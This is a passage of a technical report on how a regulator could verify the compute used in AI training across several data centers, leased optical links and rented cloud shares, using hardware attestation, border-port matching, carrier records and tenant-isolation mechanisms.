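| 3P | Specialist verifiers, at the lead Attester's request | Verdicts that the lead Attester passes on, like a passport |

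Richardson and colleagues also separate the job of checking each part from that of checking the arrangement. The second job is to confirm that a trusted verifier has appraised each part, that each part is properly attached, and that the number of parts is right. Their example is a car with three wheels, which fails even if every wheel is sound. A regulator of AI training worries instead about an extra part, such as a fourth building attached to a system that is supposed to have three.

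This vocabulary has no official status. The March 2026 version was a working draft with empty sections on privacy and security. In August, Richardson and colleagues closed the draft and moved the work to an IETF wiki.

### What chip makers could attest in 2026

Chip makers developed their attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from whoever runs the machine. It keeps them in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose contents other software on the machine can't read or change.

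For a server with H100 chips, the attested unit is eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches that join them. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool that counts the GPUs and switches, collects and appraises signed evidence from each, and then checks whether they are connected as expected. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool sends one nonce to the GPUs and another to the switches, and its summary reports the topology check as a single line, "SUCCESS". Users can't change the policy files that determine this result. Other companies' services use similar units. Intel accepts evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request, and Google Cloud has a message format for eight GPUs with four switches.

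The Vera Rubin generation extends the unit of attestation to a rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Even so, A1 would need about 206 rack attestations, and all three large pools would need 618. The scale-out links between racks lie outside these domains. The attested content NVIDIA lists for a rack's switch trays includes firmware images, bootloaders and start-up settings, none of which describes cabling.

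According to the abstract of their June 2026 conference talk, Rob Nertney and Spencer Gilson, who work on attestation at NVIDIA, planned to discuss several unsolved problems: inconsistent implementations, gaps in policy standards, and the difficulty of binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). In a relay attack, a machine forwards the challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and passes off the answer as its own.

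A regulator also faces a different adversary from the one these tools address. A developer with a limit on its compute has a reason to leave a GPU off the list, unlike a customer who is about to entrust secret data to a server. Checking that the listed devices have the expected connections won't reveal an extra device outside the expected configuration.

### Verifiable cluster configuration

O'Gara and colleagues call the missing capability "verifiable cluster configuration." They want it because accurate measurements from only some of a developer's chips don't establish a total for all of them.

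Cluster management software already shows operators much of this map, but the operator could tamper with it, and each supplier has its own tools. Hardware records are harder to falsify but less complete. A server's main processor has information about its own connections, while network cards and switches receive information only about their direct neighbors. The encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues propose could overcome this limit, since whoever supplies the decryption keys controls which chips can communicate. They also describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips allowed to connect. Chips check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap.

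They expected all of this to be harder when training spans several clusters, perhaps in different countries. A verifier that has trouble finding the edge of one cluster may have more trouble working out how many clusters took part in a run.

### A procedure for joining sites

Each device has information only about its neighbors, so a verifier can assemble the map from the devices' separate reports. The following procedure is hypothetical and untested. It relies on border ports, the ports on listed devices through which traffic can leave the listed hardware. A cable from A1 to an unlisted rack in the same room uses a border port, just as the fiber to B does.

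1. The verifier sends the same signed, unpredictable challenge to every site within one short time window.
2. Every chip, network card and switch signs the challenge together with its own identity and the identity of the device and port at the other end of each connection.
3. Each site's lead Attester returns the list of chips, the internal graph and the list of border ports.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and rejects any chip that appears twice.
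5. It joins two border ports if each one names the other.
6. It demands an explanation for every border port that remains.

The lead Attester and its evidence about layout come from RFC 9334. The shared challenge is one of two options in the draft by Richardson and colleagues; the other lets each verifier use its own nonce. This report adds the rules for joining ports, finding duplicates and explaining leftovers.

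In symbols, site $s$ returns devices $V_s$, internal links $E_s$ and border ports $B_s$. If $r(p)$ is the port that $p$ names as its neighbor, the verifier finds the links between sites and the unmatched ports as follows:

$$M = \{\{p,q\} : p \in B_s,\ q \in B_t,\ s \neq t,\ r(p)=q,\ r(q)=p\}$$

$$U = \bigcup_s B_s \setminus \bigcup_{\{p,q\} \in M} \{p,q\}$$

The combined graph contains all the devices, all the internal links and the links in $M$. The developer has to explain $U$.

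The procedure makes hidden chips easier to find because any network path between them and the listed chips must include a cable from a listed device to an unlisted one. If the listed device reports all its ports honestly, that cable appears in $U$. To keep the chips hidden, the developer would have to give a false explanation for the port, compromise the device, or avoid cables by carrying saved model weights between sites. A verifier could detect carried weights only from evidence about the training run itself.

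However, compromising one device may be enough to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Cheating would then be only as hard as compromising the least secure border switch, even if forging evidence from thousands of chips remained impossible.

A relay attack could also defeat step 5. An unlisted switch in the middle of a link could forward the identity messages between the two border ports and connect a hidden pool to the same link. Encrypting the link with keys that only the attested ports hold would stop the switch from reading the gradients or inserting others. Evidence about the fiber between the ports would also help, especially when a carrier owns the fiber.

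Current equipment can't carry out step 2, which requires a signed statement covering both the device's own identity and the neighbor at the other end of each cable.

### Applying the procedure to A1, A2 and B

Suppose A1, A2 and B each contain 14,850 Rubin GPUs. A1 has 1,000 links to A2 and 139 to B, all at 800 Gbit/s, and A2 has no direct link to B. Each site also has eight 100 Gbit/s ports to the internet. A1 has four ports to the storage system that it rents from the company behind C, and B has eight ports that its operator describes as spare.

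| Site | GPUs | Border ports | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14,850 | 1,151 | 1,000 with A2 and 139 with B | 12 |
| A2 | 14,850 | 1,008 | 1,000 with A1 | 8 |
| B | 14,850 | 155 | 139 with A1 | 16 |

The verifier obtains one connected graph of 44,550 GPUs, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, with 36 unmatched ports. If the developer had omitted B, A1's evidence would have included 139 more unmatched ports, each recorded as linked to a device that had not answered the challenge. The developer can't remove a site from the record without the verifier noticing while the remaining sites report their links to it.

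Some of the 36 explanations are easier to verify than others. An inspector can confirm that the eight spare ports at B are empty. The four storage ports need more evidence, since pools can exchange updates through a storage system. The 24 internet ports are the hardest to verify because compressed training of a trillion-parameter model would need only about 73 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of one port's capacity. The record can therefore support a claim that no other pool has a fast link to these three, but it can't rule out a partner that trains with them over the internet.

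### Reducing a site to one signed total

Developers may resist handing over the full graph because it reveals how they build their systems. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that evidence that a device runs weak firmware helps an attacker choose a target. A site could instead keep its evidence and send one signed statement, such as "60,000 H100-equivalents, 1,151 border ports", with a list of the ports. This is close to Class 2 in the draft, where the lead Attester appraises the parts itself.

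| Question | Full graph | Signed total and border ports |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute do the three sites have? | Verifier can calculate it | Verifier has to trust each total |
| How much capacity joins the sites? | Yes | Yes |
| Do two sites list the same chip? | Yes | No |
| Does each site work as one pool? | Yes | No |
| What would the total be under another definition? | Verifier can recalculate it | Only if the new boundary follows the sites |

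The verifier can still calculate from the total and the ports that the bandwidth between A1 and B is 7.5 Gbit/s per GPU. But it can't tell whether A1's internal network lets all the GPUs use that capacity, or whether A1 is two halves with no link between them.

The loss of chip identities allows a more serious deception. Suppose the developer secretly moves 1,485 GPUs from A2 to an undeclared building and fills the gap in A2's list with GPUs from A1, which can answer challenges relayed over the link between the buildings. The three totals still add up to 180,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier with the full lists would find only 43,065 different GPUs, or 174,000 H100-equivalents.

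The sites could reveal duplicate chips without sending the chips' identities. Each site would send a hash of every chip's public key combined with the shared challenge, so the same chip would produce the same hash at both sites. This hides identities only from a verifier that doesn't have the manufacturer's list of keys, since a verifier with the list could hash every entry and identify the chips.

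A signed total also depends on the program that calculated it. Richardson and colleagues suggest attesting the lead Attester's checking program, so that the outside verifier can confirm which code produced the result. The verifier would then have to examine that code once, instead of 14,850 separate pieces of evidence from the GPUs at each site.

### Different operators, laws and chip makers

If another company runs B, a lead Attester at A1 may not be able to collect B's evidence, so each site needs its own lead Attester and the verifier must combine their evidence. If B is also in another country, its government may forbid the export of detailed evidence. A national body could appraise B's evidence and send the result abroad, as in Class 3P. The foreign verifier would have to trust that body and would still need B's border ports to match with A1's.

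Legal authority matters most when a site refuses to answer. A regulator with power only over A1 would see 139 unmatched ports but couldn't compel B's operator to explain them. It could require A1 to disconnect the links until B cooperated. RFC 9334 could make cooperation easier by letting an Attester demand evidence about the Verifier before disclosing anything.

Different chip makers may use different formats for evidence. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept evidence in several formats and issue results in one. An IETF draft (2026) also proposes a common format for evidence about devices attached to protected virtual machines. Neither provides a common way to describe neighbors. If B used AMD chips and switches, a port at A1 might identify its neighbor by a cryptographic key while the port at B reported only a network address. The match between them would then be only as reliable as the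 address, which software can often change. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure identification of mixed devices as an open question.

### Snapshots and claims about a period

The joined graph is a snapshot, so it supports claims such as "A1 and B were connected at noon". A rule about training usually needs a claim about a period, such as that A1 was not connected to B at any time during a 100-day run. Existing products provide little evidence for such claims. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". Repeated challenges are technically possible, since the verification tool in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* accepts a nonce from the user and evidence collected earlier.

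Repeating the snapshot helps surprisingly little against links that operate only part of the time. Suppose A1 and B exchange an uncompressed update for a trillion parameters every 50 minutes over a single 800 Gbit/s link. The transfer takes 20 seconds, and the operator switches the link off for the rest of the interval. If the link is on for a fraction $f$ of the time, $n$ snapshots at random times detect it at least once with probability

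$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

Here $f$ is 0.67 percent, so the verifier needs 448 snapshots for a 95 percent chance of finding the link on. At an average of one snapshot an hour, that takes 19 days. With all 139 links, the transfer takes 0.14 seconds, and the verifier would need about 62,000 snapshots, which would take seven years.

Even these figures are optimistic for the verifier, because they depend on the evidence reflecting the moment when the challenge arrives. An operator who can delay the challenge for a second could switch the link off before the devices answer.

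Optical circuit switches allow a similar trick inside a site, because the ports on either side may list each other as neighbors without showing the switch between them. Suppose an optical switch at A1 connects 128 fibers, four of which leave the building. During the challenge, the operator connects the other 124 among themselves and leaves the four unused. Ten seconds later, any of the internal ports could have a path to B. The verifier can limit the hidden capacity by counting all outgoing fibers, including unused ones. If each carries one 800 Gbit/s signal, the hidden capacity can't exceed 3.2 Tbit/s. But the verifier needs an inspection or signed evidence from the optical switch to know that only four fibers leave the building.

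Verifying a claim about a period requires devices that record what happens between challenges. Each port could count the bytes it sends and the number of times its link comes up, and keep a list of every neighbor it has had. O'Gara and colleagues include monotonic counters, which can only increase, among the components for hardware-enabled mechanisms. The verifier would collect signed readings at the start and end of the period and subtract the first from the second. If neither count for a spare port at B changed, the port was unused throughout.

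The readings also need reliable times. RFC 9334 describes three methods, which suit different parts of this task:

- A signed timestamp gives the time directly, but many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside.
- A nonce with a deadline for the reply gives the earliest and latest times at which the device could have signed.
- An epoch ID is an identifier that a distributor sends to all the sites at intervals, for instance every hour. The verifier doesn't have to keep track of a separate nonce for each device, but a site can choose when to sign within the hour.

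Replacements would leave gaps in these records. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips and network equipment in large clusters regularly fail, so the approved list has to change. An operator can take a final signed reading from a switch before removing it, but not from one that has suddenly stopped working. A developer could exploit this by connecting a hidden pool through a switch and then destroying the switch. A verifier would have to record any switch without a final reading as a gap in the period claim, listing its ports and the dates of its last reading and its replacement. The verifier would also have to ask for other evidence of what those ports had carried.

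## Attesting a leased optical link between data centers

The combined record of the three large pools lists the connection between A1 and B as 139 matched pairs of border ports. The ports are separated by 1,000 km of fiber and a good deal of equipment that belongs to a carrier, a company that owns long-distance cables and sells capacity on them. A third site could join the network anywhere along that route. The verifier therefore needs to know which claims about the link the two ends can prove on their own and which depend on the carrier.

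### From a switch in A1 to a switch in B

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, describe the equipment on a typical long-distance route. A bit that leaves A1 for B passes through it in this order:

1. A switch in A1 sends the bit to a router at the edge of the building, which chooses the outgoing link.
2. A transponder converts the short-range signal into light of one precise wavelength that can travel much farther.
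3. A multiplexer combines this wavelength with many others on a single fiber.
4. Amplifiers, 60 to 100 km apart, strengthen the light without converting it to an electrical signal. A 1,000 km route needs between 9 and 16 of them.
5. At the carrier's exchange points, where several routes meet, a reconfigurable optical add-drop multiplexer (ROADM) lets some wavelengths continue and diverts others.
6. At B, a demultiplexer separates the wavelengths, a second transponder recovers the bit, and a router passes it to a switch.

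The reply goes through the same steps in the opposite direction on a second fiber, so carriers count fibers in pairs. Routes of several thousand kilometers also need regenerators, which turn the light into an electrical signal, clean it up and send it out again through new transponders.

These devices differ in how they could be used to attach a hidden pool. Amplifiers and ROADMs cannot read the data, but a ROADM can send an entire wavelength to a different city. Routers and regenerators handle the data electronically, so a modified one could copy the data or insert more.

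Some newer transceivers combine steps 1 and 2, because they fit into a router's port and produce the long-distance light themselves. Patel and colleagues (2024) gave the reach of these transceivers as 120 to 500 km, which is too short for the route to B, but later models reach farther. Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC*, tested one over links up to 1,005 km long.

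### Who controls the equipment and the keys

A developer can rent a connection in three main ways. It can lease dark fiber and light it with its own equipment, or lease a single wavelength on fiber that the carrier has already lit. It can also buy a connection over a carrier-managed network, where the carrier's routers forward its packets along with those of other customers. Contracts vary, but the usual division is as follows:

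| Arrangement | The developer controls | The carrier controls | Who holds the encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber | Routers, transponders, multiplexers and usually the amplifiers | The cable and the huts that house the amplifiers | The developer |
| Leased wavelength | Routers, and sometimes the transponders | Multiplexers, amplifiers, ROADMs and usually the transponders | The developer if its routers encrypt; the carrier if its transponders do |
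| Carrier-managed network | Routers at its own sites | Everything in between, including the choice of path | The developer if its own equipment encrypts; otherwise the carrier |

The largest cloud companies often avoid all three. Patel and colleagues report that they prefer to build their own long-distance networks and deal directly with equipment makers and construction firms. The carrier and the prover are then the same company, so the carrier's route records are just further claims by the prover. A leased link is harder for the developer to document, but it lets the verifier ask a separate carrier about the route.

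### What the two ends can show

The strongest evidence from the two ends is an encrypted session between them. With MACsec, a standard for securing Ethernet links, one port encrypts each frame (a unit of Ethernet traffic) and the other decrypts it. The ports first confirm that they hold the same long-term key, then agree on a temporary key for the traffic. Every frame carries a sequence number and a cryptographic checksum, so the receiving port can reject frames that somebody altered or replayed.

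A session proves only that both ends have the key. Operators themselves often enter the long-term key into the routers, so a dishonest developer could also enter it into a third machine. That machine could sit between the two ends, decrypt the traffic from A1, copy it to a hidden pool and encrypt it again for B. MACsec's design even allows more than two ports to share a key.

The verifier needs signed evidence that each port created its key in protected hardware and cannot export it. The port must also use that hardware to sign the attestation, or the developer could pair a genuine identity with someone else's session. If both conditions hold, a third site on the route receives only encrypted data that it cannot read or change, and the carrier's choice of route does not affect who can take part in the training run.

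Encryption in the transponder covers the whole optical signal, including the gaps between packets, so someone who taps the fiber sees a constant stream and can't tell how busy the link is. But on a leased wavelength the carrier usually owns the transponder, and the encrypted session then begins and ends at the carrier's equipment instead of the developer's routers. On a managed network, the carrier's routers may not pass MACsec frames. The developer would then need a method such as IPsec, which encrypts the contents of packets but leaves an address that the routers in between can read.

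The two ends can also show how much data they exchanged. If A1's port signs a count of the bytes it sent and B's port signs a count of the bytes it received, the totals should match except for data lost in transit. A trillion-parameter run that averages 533 Gbit/s for 100 days would add about 576 petabytes to each count, which is hard to explain as backups. The same run with compressed exchanges every 100 steps would average 73 Mbit/s and add only about 79 terabytes.

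Counters on the developer's routers are only as reliable as the routers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent taps on every wire that leaves an AI data center. The taps would record a hash of all the traffic without help from a carrier.

### What delay shows about distance

At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from A1 to B and back. A verifier can reverse this calculation. If a challenge and its signed answer take a time $t$, and the signal travels at speed $v$, the fiber between the two ports has a length of at most

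$$L \leq \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

An upper limit on distance must assume the highest plausible signal speed. Patel and colleagues give 208,188 km per second, slightly faster than the usual rule of thumb, which raises the limit for a reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds from 1,000 to 1,041 km. If part of the route used radio or hollow fiber, where signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, the limit would be nearly 1,500 km.

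The measured delay caps the distance but leaves the route open. Suppose the 1,000 km of fiber connects two buildings that are only 800 km apart in a straight line. Any point $X$ on the route must satisfy

$$d(A1, X) + d(X, B) \leq L$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance. These points fill an ellipse with A1 and B at its two foci. Its greatest distance from the line between them is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L^2 - D^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1000^2 - 800^2} = 300 \text{ km}$$

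where $D$ is the 800 km between the buildings. The cable could therefore pass through any city up to 300 km to either side of the midpoint, and perhaps through another country.

This limit applies only to equipment that the timed signal passes through. A hidden pool could connect to a router near the middle of the route by a separate cable of any length, and that cable would not delay messages between A1 and B. The router would add a small delay. Epoch AI allows about 28 microseconds for data center switches to convert a signal from light to electricity and back. That adds about 56 microseconds to a round trip, the same delay as about 5.6 km of extra fiber.

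A sudden increase in delay of that size would be visible on a leased wavelength, where the delay hardly varies, but much harder to see on a managed network, where packets wait in queues. Neither would show an increase if the extra router was already there when the verifier took its first measurement.

### Measuring the fiber from one end

*NASR* (Cam-Winget and Iannone, 2025), a proposal for new internet standards, states that the parties to a connection can audit only basic properties of its path, such as latency, throughput and congestion. That is a fair description of most connections, but receivers on long-distance optical links can now measure more.

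Sasai and colleagues, at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, built a receiver that estimates how strong the light was at each point along the fiber. The method works on ordinary traffic:

1. The receiver decodes the incoming signal and reconstructs what the transmitter must have sent.
2. It isolates a faint distortion that bright light causes in glass. At each point, the distortion is proportional to the power of the light.
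3. It separates the distortion by position. This is possible because the signal's shape changes steadily as it travels, which leaves a different pattern in the distortion from each stretch of fiber.

If $y$ is the total distortion and $p$ the power at each position (multiplied by a property of the glass), the relation is $y = Gp$. The matrix $G$ describes the pattern that each position would produce. The best estimate of $p$ is the least-squares solution

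$$\hat{p} = \left(\text{Re}[G^{\dagger}G]\right)^{-1}\text{Re}[G^{\dagger}y]$$

Previously, this calculation could need gigabytes of memory, so researchers generally ran it on separate computers. Sasai and colleagues found a version that uses 99.999 percent less memory and fits in under 1 percent of the receiver chip's area. On links of up to 1,005 km, with a reading every 2.1 km, the chip located several places with abnormal power. The method worked with transmitters from other manufacturers and did not measurably affect signal quality or power consumption. *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) lists related tests on a live network with several domains and on a 10,000 km submarine link.

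The method of measuring optical power along the fiber was designed for maintenance, but a verifier could use it to check a carrier's account of the route. Power falls along each stretch of fiber and jumps at each amplifier, so the spacing of the jumps should match the carrier's list of amplifier huts. A splitter that diverted half the light should appear as a sudden loss of power.

Receivers also report the total spreading of the signal, which grows with the length of the fiber. Standard fiber adds about 17 picoseconds per nanometer of wavelength for each kilometer, or 17,000 over 1,000 km. Suppose B's receiver reports only 10,200 while the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The light would have traveled about 600 km since a transponder last produced it, which suggests an electronic device handles the data 400 km from A1. The device could be an ordinary regenerator, and some older routes include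 equipment that cancels the spreading, so the mismatch is a reason to question the carrier but doesn't prove cheating.

These measurements have two weaknesses as evidence. The chip passes its results to the host router over an ordinary control connection, so a verifier would need the router to sign them and would have to trust it not to change them before signing. The measurements also describe only the wavelength the receiver is using, so they don't show which other wavelengths share the fiber or who uses them.

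### What only the carrier can show

| Claim | Evidence from the two ends | Evidence from the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular port in A1 exchanges data with a particular port in B | Strong, if the keys cannot leave the ports | Weak: records show where a circuit ends, not which device uses it |
| Nobody else can read or change the traffic | Strong, under the same condition | Only for encryption that the carrier provides |
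| How much data the ports exchanged | Signed counters | Its own counters, on a managed network |
| The greatest possible length of the path | Round-trip time | Route maps |
| The actual route | Partial, from optical measurements | Route maps and circuit records |
| Which circuits the developer has bought | None | Orders and invoices |
| Which wavelengths are unused | Only on fiber that the developer lights | Settings of the multiplexers and ROADMs |
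| No third site has a connection to the cable | None for other wavelengths | Circuit records and ROADM settings |

A carrier can report which wavelengths are unused because its equipment already needs that information. According to Patel and colleagues, the control software for ROADMs monitors which channels are free and which are reserved. With dark fiber, the carrier has a record of the strands it leased out, but only the developer's multiplexers show how many wavelengths are on them.

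Unused wavelengths matter because training needs few wavelengths. Suppose one fiber pair between A1 and B has 64 channels of 400 Gbit/s each, or 25.6 Tbit/s in total. Patel and colleagues give 64 channels as the maximum for plug-in transceivers on links under about 50 km, so the figure may not apply to a 1,000 km route. The total is still a reasonable and rather low estimate, since they put typical deployments at 20 to 60 Tbit/s per pair and Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s for long distances.

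| Exchange between A1 and B for a trillion-parameter model | Bandwidth | Channels needed | Share of the fiber pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, while the chips keep computing | 533 Gbit/s | 2 | 3% |
| Every step, with the chips waiting 5 percent of the time | 10.1 Tbit/s | 26 | 41% |
| Every 100 steps, while the chips keep computing | 5.3 Gbit/s | 1 | 2% |

A developer who leased two wavelengths and called them a backup line would therefore have enough capacity for ordinary data parallelism, provided its software could overlap communication with computation. The exchange every 100 steps would use little more than 1 percent of its single channel.

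The remaining wavelengths determine how quickly the developer could expand. Patel and colleagues say that many operators light only a few channels at first and add more as demand grows, without laying new fiber. They give a possible maximum of 121.6 Tbit/s for one fiber pair, or 152 channels of 800 Gbit/s each. All 139 links between A1 and B would fit on that pair. To rule out joint training, a verifier would therefore have to count strands instead of lit channels and assume the highest plausible capacity for each.

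### The state of network attestation

The IETF has published a method for checking the routers at either end of the link. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (RFC 9683; Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) explains how to attest routers, switches and firewalls. Each device needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer must also supply a certificate containing the device's serial number.

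As with a server, the verifier compares the router's start-up measurements with the manufacturer's reference values. It also requests a log of the software that the router loaded, recalculates the measurements from the log, and checks that they match the signed ones.

For the link to B, this method could confirm that a genuine router of a known type started with unmodified software. It would not show where the router is or what it connects to, because Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly exclude geographic location and connectivity. They also leave continuous checks of running software for other work. They designed the method for operators who check their own equipment, not for a regulator who may distrust the operator.

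Other proposals concern the path that packets take. In proof of transit, each router on an agreed route updates a cryptographic tag in the packet, so that the last router can confirm that the packet visited them all. Some IETF participants wanted to combine this with attestation of the routers, under the name Network Attestation for Secured Forwarding (NASR). China Mobile and China Unicom presented possible uses at a first meeting in July 2024, according to the minutes, *nasr* (2024).

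The main example at the next meeting was about Swiss banking rules. The shortest network path between Sion and Geneva runs through France, and a bank might need proof that its data took the longer path inside Switzerland. The minutes (IETF, 2025) record a basic objection that a proof of transit can show that a packet passed through certain nodes, but not that it avoided others. The IETF wiki page on the proposal puts proof of "non-transit" out of scope.

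Proof of transit has a serious limitation for a regulator of AI training, because a router could forward A1's traffic to B as agreed, send a copy to a hidden pool, and still produce a valid proof. It is also difficult to use on leased wavelengths and dark fiber, where the light may pass through no router between the two sites. It is therefore mainly useful on carrier-managed networks.

Participants at the meeting agreed, by 84 to 11, that the IETF was the right place for the problem, but 52 thought the problem was not tractable and 47 thought it was. They rejected the proposed charter for a working group by 57 to 34. The responsible director advised the proponents to do as much as possible within the existing attestation group first, and wanted to know who would implement the result. IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* lists the effort as concluded in May 2025.

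Individual drafts have continued, with mixed success:

- Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Path Routing*, proposed sending sensitive traffic only through devices that a verifier had recently checked. The draft expired in January 2026.
- The NASR architecture by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) expired in September 2025.
- Iannone and Fressancourt (2024), in *Segment Routing over IPv6 (SRv6) Proof of Transit*, proposed a version for networks in which the sender lists the routers that a packet must visit. They presented a demonstration at a conference in December 2025.
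- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SRv6 Path Verification*, address forged packets and manipulated paths in the same type of network. Two of them work at China Mobile, and their June 2026 draft is still current.
- Filsfils (2026), in *Path Tracing*, describes how routers can record the interface through which each packet left. The operator assigns the interface numbers, so a verifier would have to rely on the operator to interpret them.

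China Mobile's involvement shows that at least one large carrier is interested, but the drafts and demonstration don't show that any carrier offers such proofs to customers. None of this work addresses training one AI model across several sites.

### Shared fiber, confidentiality and borders

Until carriers' devices can sign evidence about their connections, a verifier has to rely on business records. A carrier would normally have maps of its cables, a list of circuits with their endpoints, and a plan showing which wavelength each circuit uses. An employee can alter these more easily than a hardware signature. But to go undetected, a false record has to agree with the carrier's invoices, the settings of its ROADMs, and the delay and power measured at the two ends.

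Most of these records concern other customers, whose contracts may forbid the carrier to disclose them. The carrier could instead give the verifier a count of channels without names. Suppose that of the 64 channels, the developer leases 2, other customers use 41, and 21 are unlit. The verifier would then know that the developer could add 8.4 Tbit/s at short notice by leasing the unlit channels. This would bring the developer to 23 channels, still short of the 26 it needs if its chips have to wait for each exchange. If they don't have to wait, it needs only the 2 it already has.

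The verifier usually doesn't need the other customers' names either. A circuit between two unrelated companies cannot help train the developer's model unless it ends at a device connected to the developer's chips. The carrier can therefore list only the circuits that end at A1, A2 or B, whichever customer ordered them, since a developer could order a line through another company. The verifier can compare this list with the list of border ports. An inspector can check which carriers' cables enter each building, so that the developer can't omit a carrier.

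This narrower question is less useful on a managed network, where a circuit from A1 may end at the carrier's nearest router. That router can forward packets to any of the carrier's customers. The carrier would also have to show its forwarding rules, which can change within seconds.

Backup routes can also make the timing evidence ambiguous. If a digger cuts the cable, the carrier may move the circuit to a longer path. A 1,400 km path, for example, would raise the round trip from 10 to 14 milliseconds. A dishonest developer could blame a cable cut for the delay caused by a detour through a hidden site. The verifier should ask for the carrier's repair log and check whether other customers' circuits on that cable moved at the same time.

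A route that crosses a border often involves two carriers, each with records of only its own part. A short cable joins their networks in an exchange building, which a third company may own. The verifier can treat this connection much like a pair of border ports, by requiring both carriers to name the same cable, channels and dates. If one carrier refuses, or its government treats cable maps as secret, the verifier has no information about that part of the route. Encryption between attested ports would still keep outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but the verifier would not know how much unused capacity the developer could use there.

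## Attesting the boundary of a rented share of a cloud

The developer owns nothing in share C, unlike at A1 and B, where it owns the machines and a carrier controls the route between them. The cloud provider owns C's chips, switches and the software that separates the developer from other customers, and it can move the boundary between customers by changing a setting. A verifier who accepts C as an attestation unit therefore needs evidence about the provider's settings as well as its hardware.

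### The customer's share or the provider's fabric

Suppose the provider's building contains 40,000 H100-equivalents on one scale-out network. The developer rents 4,000 of them, other customers rent 30,000, and 6,000 are idle. If the chips are all Rubin GPUs, the building has 9,900 and the developer rents 990, enough to fill 13 racks and three quarters of a fourteenth.

| Attestation unit | H100-equivalents | Total with A1, A2 and B |
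|---|---|---|
| Share C alone | 4,000 | 184,000 |
| Share C and the idle chips | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| The provider's whole fabric | 40,000 | 220,000 |

The whole fabric is the easiest unit to attest because its boundary consists of cables and walls. But attesting it would credit the developer with chips its competitors are using, and if ten customers each attested the fabric, a regulator would count the same 40,000 chips ten times. The rented share is a much better measure of what the developer used last month. The unit should also include the idle chips if the claim is about what the developer could use at short notice, since the provider can add them without taking any from another customer.

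### How providers separate customers

Cloud engineers call the customers "tenants" and the separation between them "tenant isolation." NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes how this works in the company's Infra Controller, software for running a shared AI cloud. The controller manages three networks (InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink), each with its own isolation mechanism. C therefore has a boundary on each network, and closing one does not close the others.

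Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network, for scale-out traffic. A central program, the subnet manager, configures every port and assigns partition keys, and two ports can exchange data only if they share a key. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* explains that the network itself enforces this rule, so a misconfigured server can't bypass it. NVIDIA describes the partition keys as access tokens, and they don't encrypt anything. A separate management key restricts who can change a port's settings.

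Customers create partitions and assign their ports through the Infra Controller, which checks that the partition belongs to the customer making the request. By default, the controller compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds, or after about one second if it has just changed something. If an administrator edits the network directly, the controller reverses the edit at the next comparison. However, it removes unexpected ports only from partitions whose keys it manages, so it may leave a partition with another key in place.

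On Ethernet, a provider can give each customer an overlay, a virtual network that runs on top of the shared one. VXLAN, a common method, wraps each unit of traffic in an ordinary packet and adds a number that identifies the virtual network. *ScaleAcross* (2026) puts the limit at 16 million such numbers, compared with 4,096 for the older VLAN method. The paper also uses VXLAN to connect training machines in separate emulated data centers as if they were next to each other. The technique that separates C from its neighbors could therefore also connect C to a site in another city.

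In the Infra Controller, the rules for these virtual networks run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. A machine can belong to several virtual networks at once. Customers can also connect two networks themselves (NVIDIA calls this peering), so both they and the provider can change the boundary.

The provider divides the scale-up network's switches into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, a partition can't extend beyond one rack of 72 GPUs or two linked racks of 36. Several customers can share a rack, so the 18 GPUs left over in C's fourteenth rack may belong to somebody else. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this kind of sharing on a server with eight B300 GPUs. A program called Fabric Manager offered 15 fixed partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and switching a partition on or off took 10 to 20 seconds.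 Two customers with separate two-GPU partitions each saw only their own GPUs.

UALink, a competing standard, has a similar arrangement called a virtual pod. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) concludes that isolation on scale-up networks is commonly coarse and depends on either the network's layout or privileged management software.

Some customers rent entire servers and control the operating system, which on older designs also configures the network cards. In the Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA has moved this job to the provider's DPU, which programs the scale-out cards over a dedicated connection. The cards enforce the DPU's rules in hardware. Customers can send data through the cards but can't see or change the rules. This makes it much harder for the developer to break out of C, but it also means the developer can't attest C's boundary alone, so the provider has to act as a prover too.

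| Mechanism | Who configures it | How fast it can change | Can the device sign its current rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partition keys | Customer, within limits set by the provider | Up to 60 seconds through the controller | No, only its start-up software |
| Ethernet overlay on a DPU | Customer for its own networks, provider for routing policy | As fast as the DPU applies new settings | No, only firmware and security settings |
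| NVLink partitions | Provider's software, at the customer's request | 10 to 20 seconds on a B300 server | No, only firmware and start-up settings |
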